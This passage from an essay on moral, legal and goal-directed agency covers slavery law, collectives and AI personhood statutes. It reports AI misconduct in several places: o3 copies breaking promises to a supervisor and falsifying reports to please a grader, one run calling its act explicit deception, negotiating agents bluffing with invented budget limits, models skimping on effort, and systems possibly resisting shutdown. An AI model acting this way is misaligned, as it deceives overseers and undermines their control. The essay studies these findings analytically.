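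The district attorney answered by asking the judges to look at Amy. She was a human being, he said, and nobody claimed that she was of unsound mind. Chief Justice Taney, who had written the *Dred Scott* decision two years earlier, upheld the conviction. He reasoned that a slave was "a person, and also property", and as a person had to obey the law. He acknowledged that she couldn't own anything, testify or make a contract, which meant she couldn't even have borrowed the money to pay a fine. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)*, his reasoning gave enslaved people legal obligations but gave legal rights only to slaveholders.

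Nobody in the case suggested that Amy could not understand that stealing is wrong. Even judges who enforced slavery could take such understanding for granted. One opinion in *The American Law of Slavery, 1810–1860* says that the state's legislature had treated slaves as "reasonable and accountable beings". So Amy was a moral agent. The law denied her legal agency, but only in part, because it still held her liable for her own acts.

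*Property First, Humanity Second* (Higginbotham and Kopytoff, 1989) describes other legal powers of enslaved Virginians. They could sue for their freedom, had certain procedural protections in criminal trials, and could change their owners' legal position. For four or five years, a man named Gore sent hides to a tannery through his slaves, who passed on his instructions. During a dispute about interest on the bill, he claimed that they were not his agents because he had never authorised them in writing. The Virginia court rejected this claim in 1833, so Gore's slaves could bind him to a bargain, although they couldn't bind themselves. Roman slaves could do more. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), they had no legal personality but could use a fund called a *peculium* to operate as more than mere agents for their masters.

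One of Taney's reasons helps explain why it is hard to find a moral agent with no legal agency at all. If the statute didn't cover slaves, he argued, a criminal could train a slave to rob the mail and escape punishment himself, since the slave couldn't testify against him. States that stop people from making contracts usually still want to punish them. Kurki gives married women under the old common law as another example of people denied some aspects of legal personhood. The law merged much of a wife's legal status into her husband's, but courts could still convict her of crimes.

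Amy's case refutes the narrower claim that every moral agent can make contracts or own property, and it suggests how to refute the broader claim that every moral agent is a legal agent. If Taney had accepted Howard's argument, Amy would have been immune from the federal statute but just as capable of seeing that theft is wrong. A legal system could give her the same immunity from every other law and refuse to recognise anything she did. She would then have no legal agency, though her moral agency would be unchanged. This case is imagined, but it seems possible, since it only requires judges to rule differently.

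People who lived before courts or statutes existed are probably a real example of moral agents who were not legal agents. They must have kept and broken promises much as we do, but they had no law to act under. Someone who counts every enforced custom as law won't accept this example and would have to consider the argument about Amy instead.

### A club that is not a legal person

Suppose forty people in an English village form a walking club with written rules, an elected committee and some savings. They don't register it as a company, so it is an unincorporated association, which English law doesn't treat as a separate person. If the club hires a coach and doesn't pay, the coach company has to sue the members who made or authorised the contract.

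The club might still meet List's conditions for moral agency. It can reach its own judgments by voting on premises, as the ferry company's board did. If it unfairly expels a member, she can complain, and the committee can consider her reasons and readmit her. Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held for the view that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible.

Velasquez would blame the members and not the club. Even List's supporters should hesitate, because such clubs are subject to some laws. In 2008 the English Court of Appeal held that prosecutors could charge an unincorporated golf club after heating oil from its premises polluted a watercourse. The word "person" in an English statute normally includes unincorporated bodies, so the golf club could be prosecuted under the same word that had applied to Amy. The walking club is therefore a weaker example than Amy,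 because its legal agency, like hers, is only partly missing, and its moral agency is disputed.

### Whether moral agency requires goals

The remaining claim is that moral agency entails goal-directed agency. Examples can't prove an entailment, so the argument has to start from what moral agency is. Brey (2014) describes the traditional notion of a moral agent as a being that can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Such a being must be able to act on moral reasons. Suppose a woman sees that she ought to drive her sick neighbour to hospital, and does so for that reason. She looks for her keys, goes round a closed road and stops when they arrive. If she had organised none of her behaviour around getting him there, she would not have acted on that reason. Acting on moral reasons requires the ability to organise one's behaviour around what those reasons support, which is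 goal-directed agency.

Moral people don't always aim at good results. A witness may tell the truth because lying is wrong, whatever happens to the defendant. But she still has a goal, which is for the jury to know what she saw, so she looks for accurate words and corrects a lawyer who misunderstands her.

A counterexample would have to be someone who pursues no goals but whom we could fairly blame. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, still have goals, so they are not a counterexample. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, for instance, dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung counts people with the syndrome as agents who lack only "efficacy", the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.

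A patient who can't even blink can still try to remember a poem or resolve to forgive her brother, and her wishes still explain what she would do if she recovered. If pursuing a goal requires outward movement, acting on a moral reason should require it too, so she would lack both forms of agency. If a capacity she can't currently use is enough for moral agency, it should also be enough for goal-directed agency.

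The claim that a moral agent must be able to pursue goals is also compatible with blaming people for things they weren't trying to do. The man whose job was to close the bow doors of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was asleep when it sailed, so he wasn't aiming at anything. If he deserved blame, it was because he could have made sure the doors were shut by setting an alarm or asking someone to wake him.

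### Floridi and Sanders on morality without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) use a much broader definition of moral agency. For them, an agent must respond to its surroundings, and be able to change its state without a stimulus and change the rules by which its state changes. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They call this "mind-less morality" because it requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. It doesn't require goals either, although they think one could easily add that condition.

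A spam filter that learns its user's preferences could qualify as a moral agent, since losing an important message would be bad for the user. So could a rescue dog that finds a missing child. Floridi and Sanders argue that moral evaluation involves more than deciding whom to blame. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but killed him anyway. They would say he was accountable for this evil because he was its source, but not responsible for it, and they think software can be accountable in the same way.

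This distinction may be useful, especially to someone who has to decide which part of a system to repair. But Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software. If they found one of their moral agents that had no goals, it would therefore not be an example of a *blameworthy* thing without goals. It isn't cheating to set such a case aside. Moral agency has meant fitness for praise or blame from the start, and they accept that their agents can lack it. (The filter and the dog aren't examples of this kind anyway, because both have goals on undemanding accounts.)

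Their definition also makes agency depend on which features of a thing an observer takes into account. They discuss a machine made of about 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads, which learns to play noughts and crosses as its operator adds or removes beads after each game. The machine counts as an agent to someone who sees only the games, because it seems to change its own rules, but not to someone who can see the beads and so can tell that it follows one fixed rule throughout. Blame doesn't seem to depend on the observer in this way, since a thief still deserves blame after a neuroscientist works out what is happening in his brain.

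Moral agency does seem to entail goal-directed agency, at least on accounts that define goals by how a thing behaves or by its beliefs and desires. The inference is less secure if only self-maintaining things can have goals, as Barandiaran and his colleagues hold. Someone who accepts that view and thinks a company or machine can act on moral reasons might conclude that it is a moral agent without goals.

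### What the surviving entailment rules out

Five of the six entailments fail, and the sixth, from moral agency to goal pursuit, probably holds. Moral agency doesn't entail legal agency, so none of the three forms of agency entails both of the others. When people say that none of them entails the rest, they are therefore right if "the rest" means both of the others, but probably wrong if it means either.

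The surviving entailment is most useful for ruling out blame. If something has no goals, nobody can fairly blame it, so there is no need to investigate its grasp of moral reasons. Showing that it has goals leaves the question of blame open.

Even together, goal-directed and legal agency do not seem to guarantee moral agency. The trading firm that can't take a moral objection into account is a counterexample, and List and Velasquez would both deny that it deserves blame, though for different reasons. The counterexample works only if the firm really has goals, so it is less certain than the rat or Larkfield.

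### Whether the three senses merely share a word

One might object that "agent" is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, which can mean the side of a river or a business that lends money. Pointing out that some legal agents have no goals would then be as silly as pointing out that some river banks have no money. *(No) Separation of Concerns* gives this objection some support, since it distinguishes what software engineers mean by "agentic" from what philosophers mean by "agency".

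But the senses of "agent" are related, unlike the senses of "bank". If being a moral agent requires having goals, the moral sense includes part of the goal-directed sense. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats the legal and philosophical sense as the capabilities sense plus moral responsibility. This is roughly right for moral agency but, as Larkfield shows, wrong for legal agency.

People also draw conclusions from one sense of agency to another, which they don't do with the two senses of "bank". Peters, for example, denied Tommy a legal right partly because Tommy couldn't answer for his actions. Such inferences would be worth refuting even if the senses had nothing in common, because courts and scholars actually make them.

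### Whether legal agency is only a fiction

Another objection is that companies and ships don't really act in law, because there are always people behind them. Chesterman points out that companies are made up of people, and that their decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. He also thinks a state could give some kind of legal personality to almost anything, including an AI system. That may make this status look like a pretence.

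But if legal agency is a fiction because the law creates it, human legal agency is a fiction too. Kurki describes the jurist Hans Kelsen's distinction between a human being, who is flesh and blood, and a legal person, which is just a set of rights and duties. On this view, the law constructs an adult's legal person as much as it constructs a company's. Even if one doesn't accept all of Kelsen's theory, no biological fact makes a signature binding. Something can also depend on invented rules and still be true, as it is true that bishops move diagonally in chess.

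The point about people in the background is correct, but it doesn't show that the entailments hold. Perhaps nothing could be a legal agent unless someone with goals had made the law or registered the company. This would mean that legal agents depend on *other* things that have goals, not that they have goals themselves. Similarly, every portrait depends on someone who can paint, but it doesn't follow that the portrait can paint.

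Anyone who still finds the objection convincing about ships can drop them from the argument, since Larkfield refutes the same claims.

### Whether agency is too gradual for clean cases

All three forms of agency seem to come in degrees, so the table's "yes" and "no" entries may be artificial. Dung replaces the question of whether something is an agent with a profile along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Cats score highly on autonomy because they learn and acquire new preferences. A chatbot that acts only when someone prompts it lacks even minimal autonomy, though it may still have goals. Dung doesn't assume that one can always say which of two systems has more agency overall.

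A graded property can still be completely absent. Dung himself says that a table has no goals, and that a pocket calculator has none either, because it doesn't persistently seek or maintain any state. Wealth and height also come in degrees, but one tall man with no money refutes the claim that all tall people are rich. The rat has goals to a considerable degree but no moral agency, and Larkfield has the full legal capacities of a company but no goals. Moving the borderline slightly either way wouldn't affect these cases.

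A moral agent needs some capacity to pursue goals, but having more of that capacity doesn't make it more of a moral agent. For example, a cat can affect the world much more easily than a person with locked-in syndrome can, but only the person can be a moral agent.

The objection is also right about children and about Amy, for whom a plain "yes" or "no" would be misleading. But the parts of legal agency often vary separately, not along a single scale. Amy could commit a crime but couldn't make a contract, while the German eight-year-old could make a contract with his pocket money but couldn't commit a crime, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is more of a legal agent.

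## Asking the three questions of AI systems

An airline's chatbot writes one reply to a customer who asks whether she can get a refund on a flight to a funeral. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, spends a day rebuilding a company's payment system by itself. A recommender, tuned by its engineers to get as many clicks as possible, picks the next video for each of a million viewers. None of the three is an agent in law, and any legal effects of what they do belong to people or companies. It is harder to say whether any of them pursues goals or could deserve blame.

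### What the three systems might be pursuing

Suppose the recommender estimates that 6% of viewers like Ana would click on an angry rant and 4% on a careful documentary, so it shows Ana the rant. Nobody told it to prefer rants, and if tastes changed and the engineers kept retraining it on new clicks, it would soon show her something else. We can therefore predict its choices better by assuming it is trying to get clicks than by using any list of videos. But this flexibility comes from the retraining. If the engineers stopped, it might go on showing rants long after viewers like Ana had lost interest, and it would then fail Kenton's test, as an ordinary thermostat does.

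The chatbot's single reply is much weaker evidence of a goal. Dung thinks we can best predict a large language model's behavior by ascribing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Once a company has trained the model to be helpful, we can probably predict more by ascribing to it the goal of giving useful answers. But a printed page of frequently asked questions might have given the customer the same answer, and the page isn't trying to do anything. Someone who watched the chatbot handle thousands of different questions would have better evidence, so the doubt comes mostly from having only one reply.

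The coding agent can run into many obstacles in a day's work and find ways around them. Most of the recent evidence about goal pursuit comes from such systems.

### Persistence and effort

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system. They set up four kinds of failure. Software the agent needed was missing, it lacked permission to use certain files, other programs blocked its connections, and its settings became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures at random. The agent sometimes failed, but it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs were then hopeless, so the agent dropped its whole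 approach and tried another, sometimes in a different programming language.

This behaviour seems to meet Bennett's unity condition, since a working server is the only thing that links such different attempts. The agent's persistence is weaker evidence, because overtrained mice also persist. An equivalent of the devaluation test for rats would let the agent discover, halfway through, that the company had closed the project and no longer needed a server. The scoring is also open to some doubt, because an AI system, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. The figure of zero therefore depends partly on its judgment of what counted as the same goal.

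In a second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down and get access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges. The agents bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions. Inventing a limit is a sensible way to get a lower price, so the bluffing is some evidence of goal pursuit, though a model might also bluff because negotiators often do in the texts it learned from. The perfect record of agreement is more ambiguous, because a buyer who really wants to keep costs down should sometimes walk away.

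A system can have a goal and still not try very hard to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are unreliable, so repeating them helps. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model would average 17 cm if it used its measuring skill fully. If it actually averages 16 cm, it achieves half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. A model that is poor at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

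Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

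These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current coding agent would do. The method is still useful because it separates lack of effort from lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may show only that a system lacks an ability. It proposes examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour, looking for a representation of its surroundings and a plan of several steps. Finding these would be fairly direct evidence of the first kind of state that Christian List requires.

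A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt, and that companies may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A model that skimps on measuring in order to finish sooner is pursuing a goal that the user didn't give it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

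Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores each attempt and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can watch the model and tell which of the two it learned.

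Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They then trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. ("Belief" here can mean just information that guides what a model does.) Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

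| Version of o3 | Copy that learned the grader rewards finishing | Copy that learned the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and in the late version they were about 68 times as high. The same pattern appeared in another task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

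The researchers also tried beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's supposed preference gained influence over the model as training went on. The evidence that the grader gained influence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The balance of influence changed much less when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law against one another. The researchers also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. On one style choice, switching the grader's supposed preference moved the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

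The experiment resembles the one in which the cheese moves and the mouse has a chance to find out. When Højmark and colleagues changed what the late version believed about the grader, its behaviour changed to match. If it had broken promises out of a fixed habit of finishing tasks, the two copies should have behaved much more alike. The result doesn't show whether the model wanted high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, or was treating the grader as a boss. On all three readings, its behaviour was organised around an outcome its developers had not intended.

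These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a behaviour that a model shows in certain kinds of task rather than a fixed trait of the model, much as the lever tests classified each of a mouse's behaviours separately.

### Definitions on which the answer is no

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They use an enactive definition, on which agency arises from a body's continual interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium qualifies because it keeps adjusting its movements to survive, which is its own goal. An AI system, they argue, pursues only objectives that people have programmed into it, has no body to engage with the world through,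 and can't adapt beyond its training.

The last claim seems to conflict with the behaviour of an agent that switches programming languages when its first plan fails, although the agent's underlying network usually stays fixed while it works. The promise experiment counts against the claim about objectives, because OpenAI presumably didn't set out to make o3 favour a grader over the company's own leaders, yet the training produced that tendency. Even if every goal did come from a programmer, a system could still pursue it, as a soldier can pursue a goal that came from an officer. That leaves only the denial's requirement that an agent have a body and a goal rooted in its own survival.

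In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion about language models. They use the kind of definition Barandiaran earlier proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent produces and maintains itself and sets its own norms. A language model doesn't produce itself, and nothing it writes keeps it going. If the coding agent failed at every task for a day, it would be in no worse condition afterward.

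Someone who holds one of these views can consistently say that the coding agent isn't an agent, but can't infer from this that it won't find another way to finish the job when somebody blocks the first one. Their definitions concern where its goals come from and what is at stake for it, rather than the behavior that the experiments examine.

### Profiles instead of a yes or no

Some writers think it's a mistake to ask for a single answer. Dung's five-scale profile is one alternative. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also score autonomy and efficacy, and add goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle). They want to know how much oversight a system needs, so they don't require it to have anything like human beliefs. Their autonomy scale adapts one engineers use for self-driving cars and starts with systems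 that can do only what a person dictates. They profile the Go program AlphaGo, Waymo's driverless cars, ChatGPT-3.5, and a version of Claude 3.5 that can use software tools.

A rough profile of the chatbot, the coding agent and the recommender, using scales from both accounts, might look like this:

| Scale | Chatbot giving one reply | Coding agent working for a day | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
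| Autonomy | Waits for a question | Needs a task, then works alone | Runs all the time |
| Efficacy | Only produces text | Changes files and running software | Decides what people see |
| Planning | Within one reply | Over many hours | None, if only the next click counts |
| Generality | Very wide | Wide | Narrow |

Dung would call one system more of an agent than another overall only if it scored at least as high on every scale and higher on some. The recommender has more autonomy than the chatbot but much less generality, so neither is more of an agent overall. The profile of scores still helps people decide what to worry about. A coding agent can do damage for hours before anyone checks on it, while a recommender does the same narrow thing to a million people.

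A profile doesn't entirely replace the yes-or-no question. Dung treats goal-directedness as a condition for the other four scales, because a robot that moved at random would have nothing to plan for, however freely it moved. None of the scales measures fitness for blame. His scale for intentionality comes closest, since a high score requires a system to examine its own reasons and endorse or reject them. Korsgaard thinks a dog lacks this ability. But a thief can examine his reasons carefully and consider only whether he'll be caught, so this ability alone doesn't show that a system can grasp a moral reason.

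### Whether an AI system could deserve blame

The recommender is an easy case. It can register that Ana clicks on rants, but it can't take into account whether they are bad for her when it selects what to show her next, unless the engineers change what it measures. If it has a goal, then, like the rat, it has one without being a moral agent.

The chatbot and the coding agent are harder cases, because a language model can explain quite well why it is wrong to break a promise. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides philosophers who write about such systems into two camps. The accommodating camp thinks a machine with a sufficiently complex organisation could be a moral agent. The sceptical camp thinks current machines can't be, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

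List belongs to the accommodating camp, though his argument is conditional. His conditions for blaming a company were moral judgment, information and control, and he stated them without reference to neurons. He also describes organised groups as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics, so he thinks anyone who blames companies should accept that a computer could deserve blame too. He didn't claim in 2021 that any existing computer did.

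The comparison with companies is weaker in one respect, because a company can respond to a moral complaint through people who understand it, and a language model has no people in it. List replies that some other mechanism might allow an AI system to respond. That may be true, but someone would have to show that a particular system has such a mechanism, whereas we can take for granted that the members of an ethics committee can understand right and wrong.

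List describes two ways of building moral judgment into an AI system. Engineers could write moral rules into the system, or they could train it on examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. It is easier to check in advance that a system will follow written rules, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Training may capture more of our moral judgments, but it is harder to know beforehand what the system has learned.

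On the sceptical side, Kenneth Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and must know basic moral concepts, and that both require consciousness. Formosa and colleagues call this the standard view. Consciousness isn't sufficient on this view, since a bear that steals campers' food is conscious but nobody can fairly blame it. The dispute is over whether consciousness is necessary. Formosa and colleagues leave room for a limited kind of moral agency without it, in future systems that could weigh moral considerations across a wide range of unfamiliar cases, but a toaster that switched on a warning light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would be far too limited to count.

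In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires commitments that one owns. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks one, often with some randomness. Keshet says that the meaning of the words comes from people, and that picking at random is not choosing. Keshet is right about randomness, since making a thermostat behave randomly wouldn't give it a choice, but List's argument doesn't depend on randomness. Keshet also makes the stronger claim that rules for turning inputs into outputs fully describe what the model does, and that no reasons guide it. But even if rules fully describe what the model does, reasons could still guide it. Dennett's Martians could describe a stockbroker's purchase of shares entirely in terms of physics, and the stockbroker would still have bought them for a reason.

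Evidence about behaviour bears on List's conditions, though it can't settle whether consciousness is necessary. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes judging the moral abilities of language models by what they do, because nobody can see clearly how they work inside. It still holds that the models only simulate moral understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and need not have a stable one of its own. The paper counts the failures of current models as evidence against robust moral competence.

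The promise experiment supports this. In one run, the late version of o3 described what it was about to do as explicit deception, and then did it. The model resembled the young children who said they ought to share their stickers and then kept most of them. In Wallace's terms, it showed some grasp of a moral reason but didn't govern its conduct by it. Højmark and colleagues describe their printed examples as cherry-picked, so this run may not be typical.

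A defender of the model's moral agency could object that a clerk who is honest only when the auditor is watching still deserves blame. We blame the clerk because we think he could have been honest for the right reason. Nobody knows whether the model could have been. The late version kept its promise in 91% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, which shows only that it could keep a promise when it expected a reward for doing so. It also kept its promise in 13% of runs when it had learned the opposite. A concern for honesty might explain those runs, but they might just as well be mistakes.

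If blame requires consciousness, each of the three systems can deserve blame only if it turns out to be conscious. On List's view, the recommender doesn't qualify, and the other two would qualify only if moral reasons can change what they do even when rewards favor doing something else.

### "It has no moral understanding, so it can't pursue harmful ends"

Even people who keep the three senses of "agent" apart in theory can slip from one to another when they argue about AI. One such argument runs as follows:

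1. An AI system has no intentions and no moral understanding.
2. Anything that lacks these is a mere tool.
3. A mere tool has no ends of its own.
4. So an AI system can't pursue harmful ends.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). He wrote that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. Gervais and Nay use the term "metaphysical denial" for a similar legal argument, that AI systems can't have intentions because they aren't conscious, so responsibility must always go back to a human. The legal argument needn't imply that the systems are harmless. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite as an example, describe AI programs as *risky* agents without intentions.

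A rat in a grain store has no moral understanding, and if Davidson is right it has no intentions either. It still gnaws through sacks to get at the grain, and it looks for another way in when the farmer blocks its hole. The farmer loses the grain even though the rat doesn't mean to harm anyone. So either the rat isn't a mere tool and the second premise is false, or it is one and the third premise is false.

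The argument would be sound if its first premise were that the system has no goals even in the undemanding sense, meaning that its behaviour isn't organised around any outcome. That is true of an engineless barge. Showing that it is also true of a coding agent would require testing the agent, and the tests so far suggest the opposite. Even if it were true, the conclusion would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a system without goals can still cause harm, just as a drifting barge can sink a yacht.

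### "It chose the action, so its maker isn't to blame"

An airline has actually tried something like this defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. As a tribunal in British Columbia understood it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made Air Canada pay. In moral terms, the reasoning is:

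1. The system selected the action, and its maker didn't.
2. Whoever selects an action is to blame for it.
3. If the system is to blame, its maker isn't.
4. So the system is to blame, and its maker isn't.

A dog that bites a visitor also selected the action, at least in the sense that nobody made it bite. We don't blame the dog, because it isn't a moral agent, so the second premise is false. If its keeper knew that it bit people and left the gate open, we blame the keeper. (The keeper may also have to pay without having been careless, but that concerns liability and not blame.)

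The third premise fails because blame can be shared, as when a man talks his friend into a burglary. Even if an AI system were a moral agent, its maker could still be partly to blame for having built it carelessly. List compares makers to parents, who usually aren't responsible for what their adult children do. But this is partly because adult children can answer for themselves, and nobody has shown that an AI system can.

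Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker of a learning machine can't in principle predict what it will do, and so can't be responsible for what it does. He didn't blame the machine either, and concluded that there may be nobody to blame. List agrees that such gaps in responsibility are possible, but doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse the maker. The keeper of a tiger can't predict whom it will attack or when, but knows that it might attack somebody. Similarly, if a company has read that AI systems invent budget limits when they negotiate, and uses one to negotiate anyway, it can't claim to be surprised when its own system does so.

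Justifying the conclusion requires showing that the system could respond to moral reasons and had the information and control it needed, and that its maker took proper care in building it, testing it and deciding where to use it. If only the maker's care is established, the result is an accident for which nobody is to blame.

### "The law calls it a tool, so it will behave like one"

Hardly anyone would put this argument so baldly, but it is easy to assume its conclusion when discussing whether AI systems should have rights. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have all worried that such rights would outlaw a switch for shutting down dangerous systems. Their worry concerns what the law would let people do, and it doesn't depend on any mistake about how the systems would behave. The mistake would be to go on to reason like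 this:

1. The law treats an AI system as a tool.
2. Whatever the law treats as a tool has no aims that could conflict with its owner's.
3. So an AI system that has no rights will let its owner switch it off.

A horse is its owner's property and can be sold regardless of what it wants, but it may still refuse a fence, throw its rider and head back to the stable. Making horses legal persons would not change this behavior. The paper makes a similar point about AI. Even if nobody needs permission to switch off an advanced system, doing so may be harder when the system actively resists than completing the paperwork to switch off one that has rights and cooperates.

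The law can affect how a system behaves, though not just by what it calls the system. If companies have to pay for the damage their coding agents do, they have a reason to build agents that stop when told to. The paper also suggests that an advanced system might cooperate less with people who treat it as an object they can delete at will. That is speculative, but if it is right, calling such a system a tool could make it less cooperative.

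The second premise could be true if the law worked differently. At present, the law classes a coding agent as a tool before anyone has tested it. If regulators instead classed a system as a tool only after trying hard to find aims that conflicted with its owner's, the label would be evidence about its behaviour, as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. The label would be only as reliable as the tests behind it.

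## Legal treatment of AI on the model of companies, ships and tools

If a coding agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can sue the company that used the agent, and perhaps the one that built it, but not the agent. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States or anywhere else, although Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot named Sophia in 2017 as a publicity stunt. The law attributes what AI systems do to people and companies. Some scholars think this won't work for systems that nobody supervises or owns, and they have proposed treating such systems more like ships or companies.

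### Attributing an AI's acts to the people behind it

If a hotel's software orders 400 towels from a supplier's software, the hotel owes the money under American laws on electronic contracts, even if no human reviewed the order. Gervais and Nay explain that the hotel's decision to use the software for purchasing provides the necessary intention. Contract law has never required much more intention than this. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had only been joking, but a Virginia court held him to it because his words and conduct had looked serious.

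Gervais and Nay call AI systems "non-personal agents" whose conduct counts as that of an identifiable person or company. DeMott would object that an agent has to be a person. On both accounts, a hotel would owe for towels its software ordered, and the software itself would have no legal agency.

Harm is more difficult because liability often depends on what someone intended or how careful they were. According to Gervais and Nay, Ayres and Balkin say the law can deal with things that have no intentions either by ascribing intentions to them or by comparing their behaviour with a standard, usually that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe others less care just because they have replaced a human worker with a program. If a delivery firm's driving software runs a red light, a court can ask whether a reasonable driver would have stopped and, if so, make the firm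 pay for any harm.

California has also barred the defence that Air Canada seemed to be trying. Under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, so liability isn't automatic.

AI companies don't always attribute their chatbots' words in the same way. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, give the example of Character.AI. The mother of a fourteen-year-old sued the company after he had talked to its chatbot for months and then killed himself. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that the chatbot was a service, so product liability law didn't apply. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither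 argument. xAI has told a court that its chatbot Grok's output is protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name.

This may be consistent, because the law can attribute an act to a company for one purpose and not for another, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Bilta*. But the court had a reason for treating the purposes differently, and a company's convenience is not a reason to do so.

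### States that rule out AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American law denying personhood to AI in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, which were its sponsors' main concern. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Utah did in 2024. Utah's law also covers plants, weather and atmospheric gases, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Tennessee has since become the fourth state with such a law.

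Lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood since 2022 (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). The Oklahoma House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further and declare that AI systems are not sentient. Among other things, they also say that an AI system can't marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm.

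These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The laws don't cover whether an AI system may run a company, which is already a legal person.

Laws that deny AI personhood also don't settle who pays for harm. A manufacturer can agree that its product isn't a person and still argue that the harm was an accident for which nobody is liable. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds that the law already has ways to hold several parties responsible, and that a ban on AI liability doesn't make them more precise. A proposal that Representative Adrielle Camuel announced in Kentucky in September would confirm both that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to escape criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*),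 though only the second rule would stop a defendant from blaming the machine.

### Treating an ownerless system as a ship

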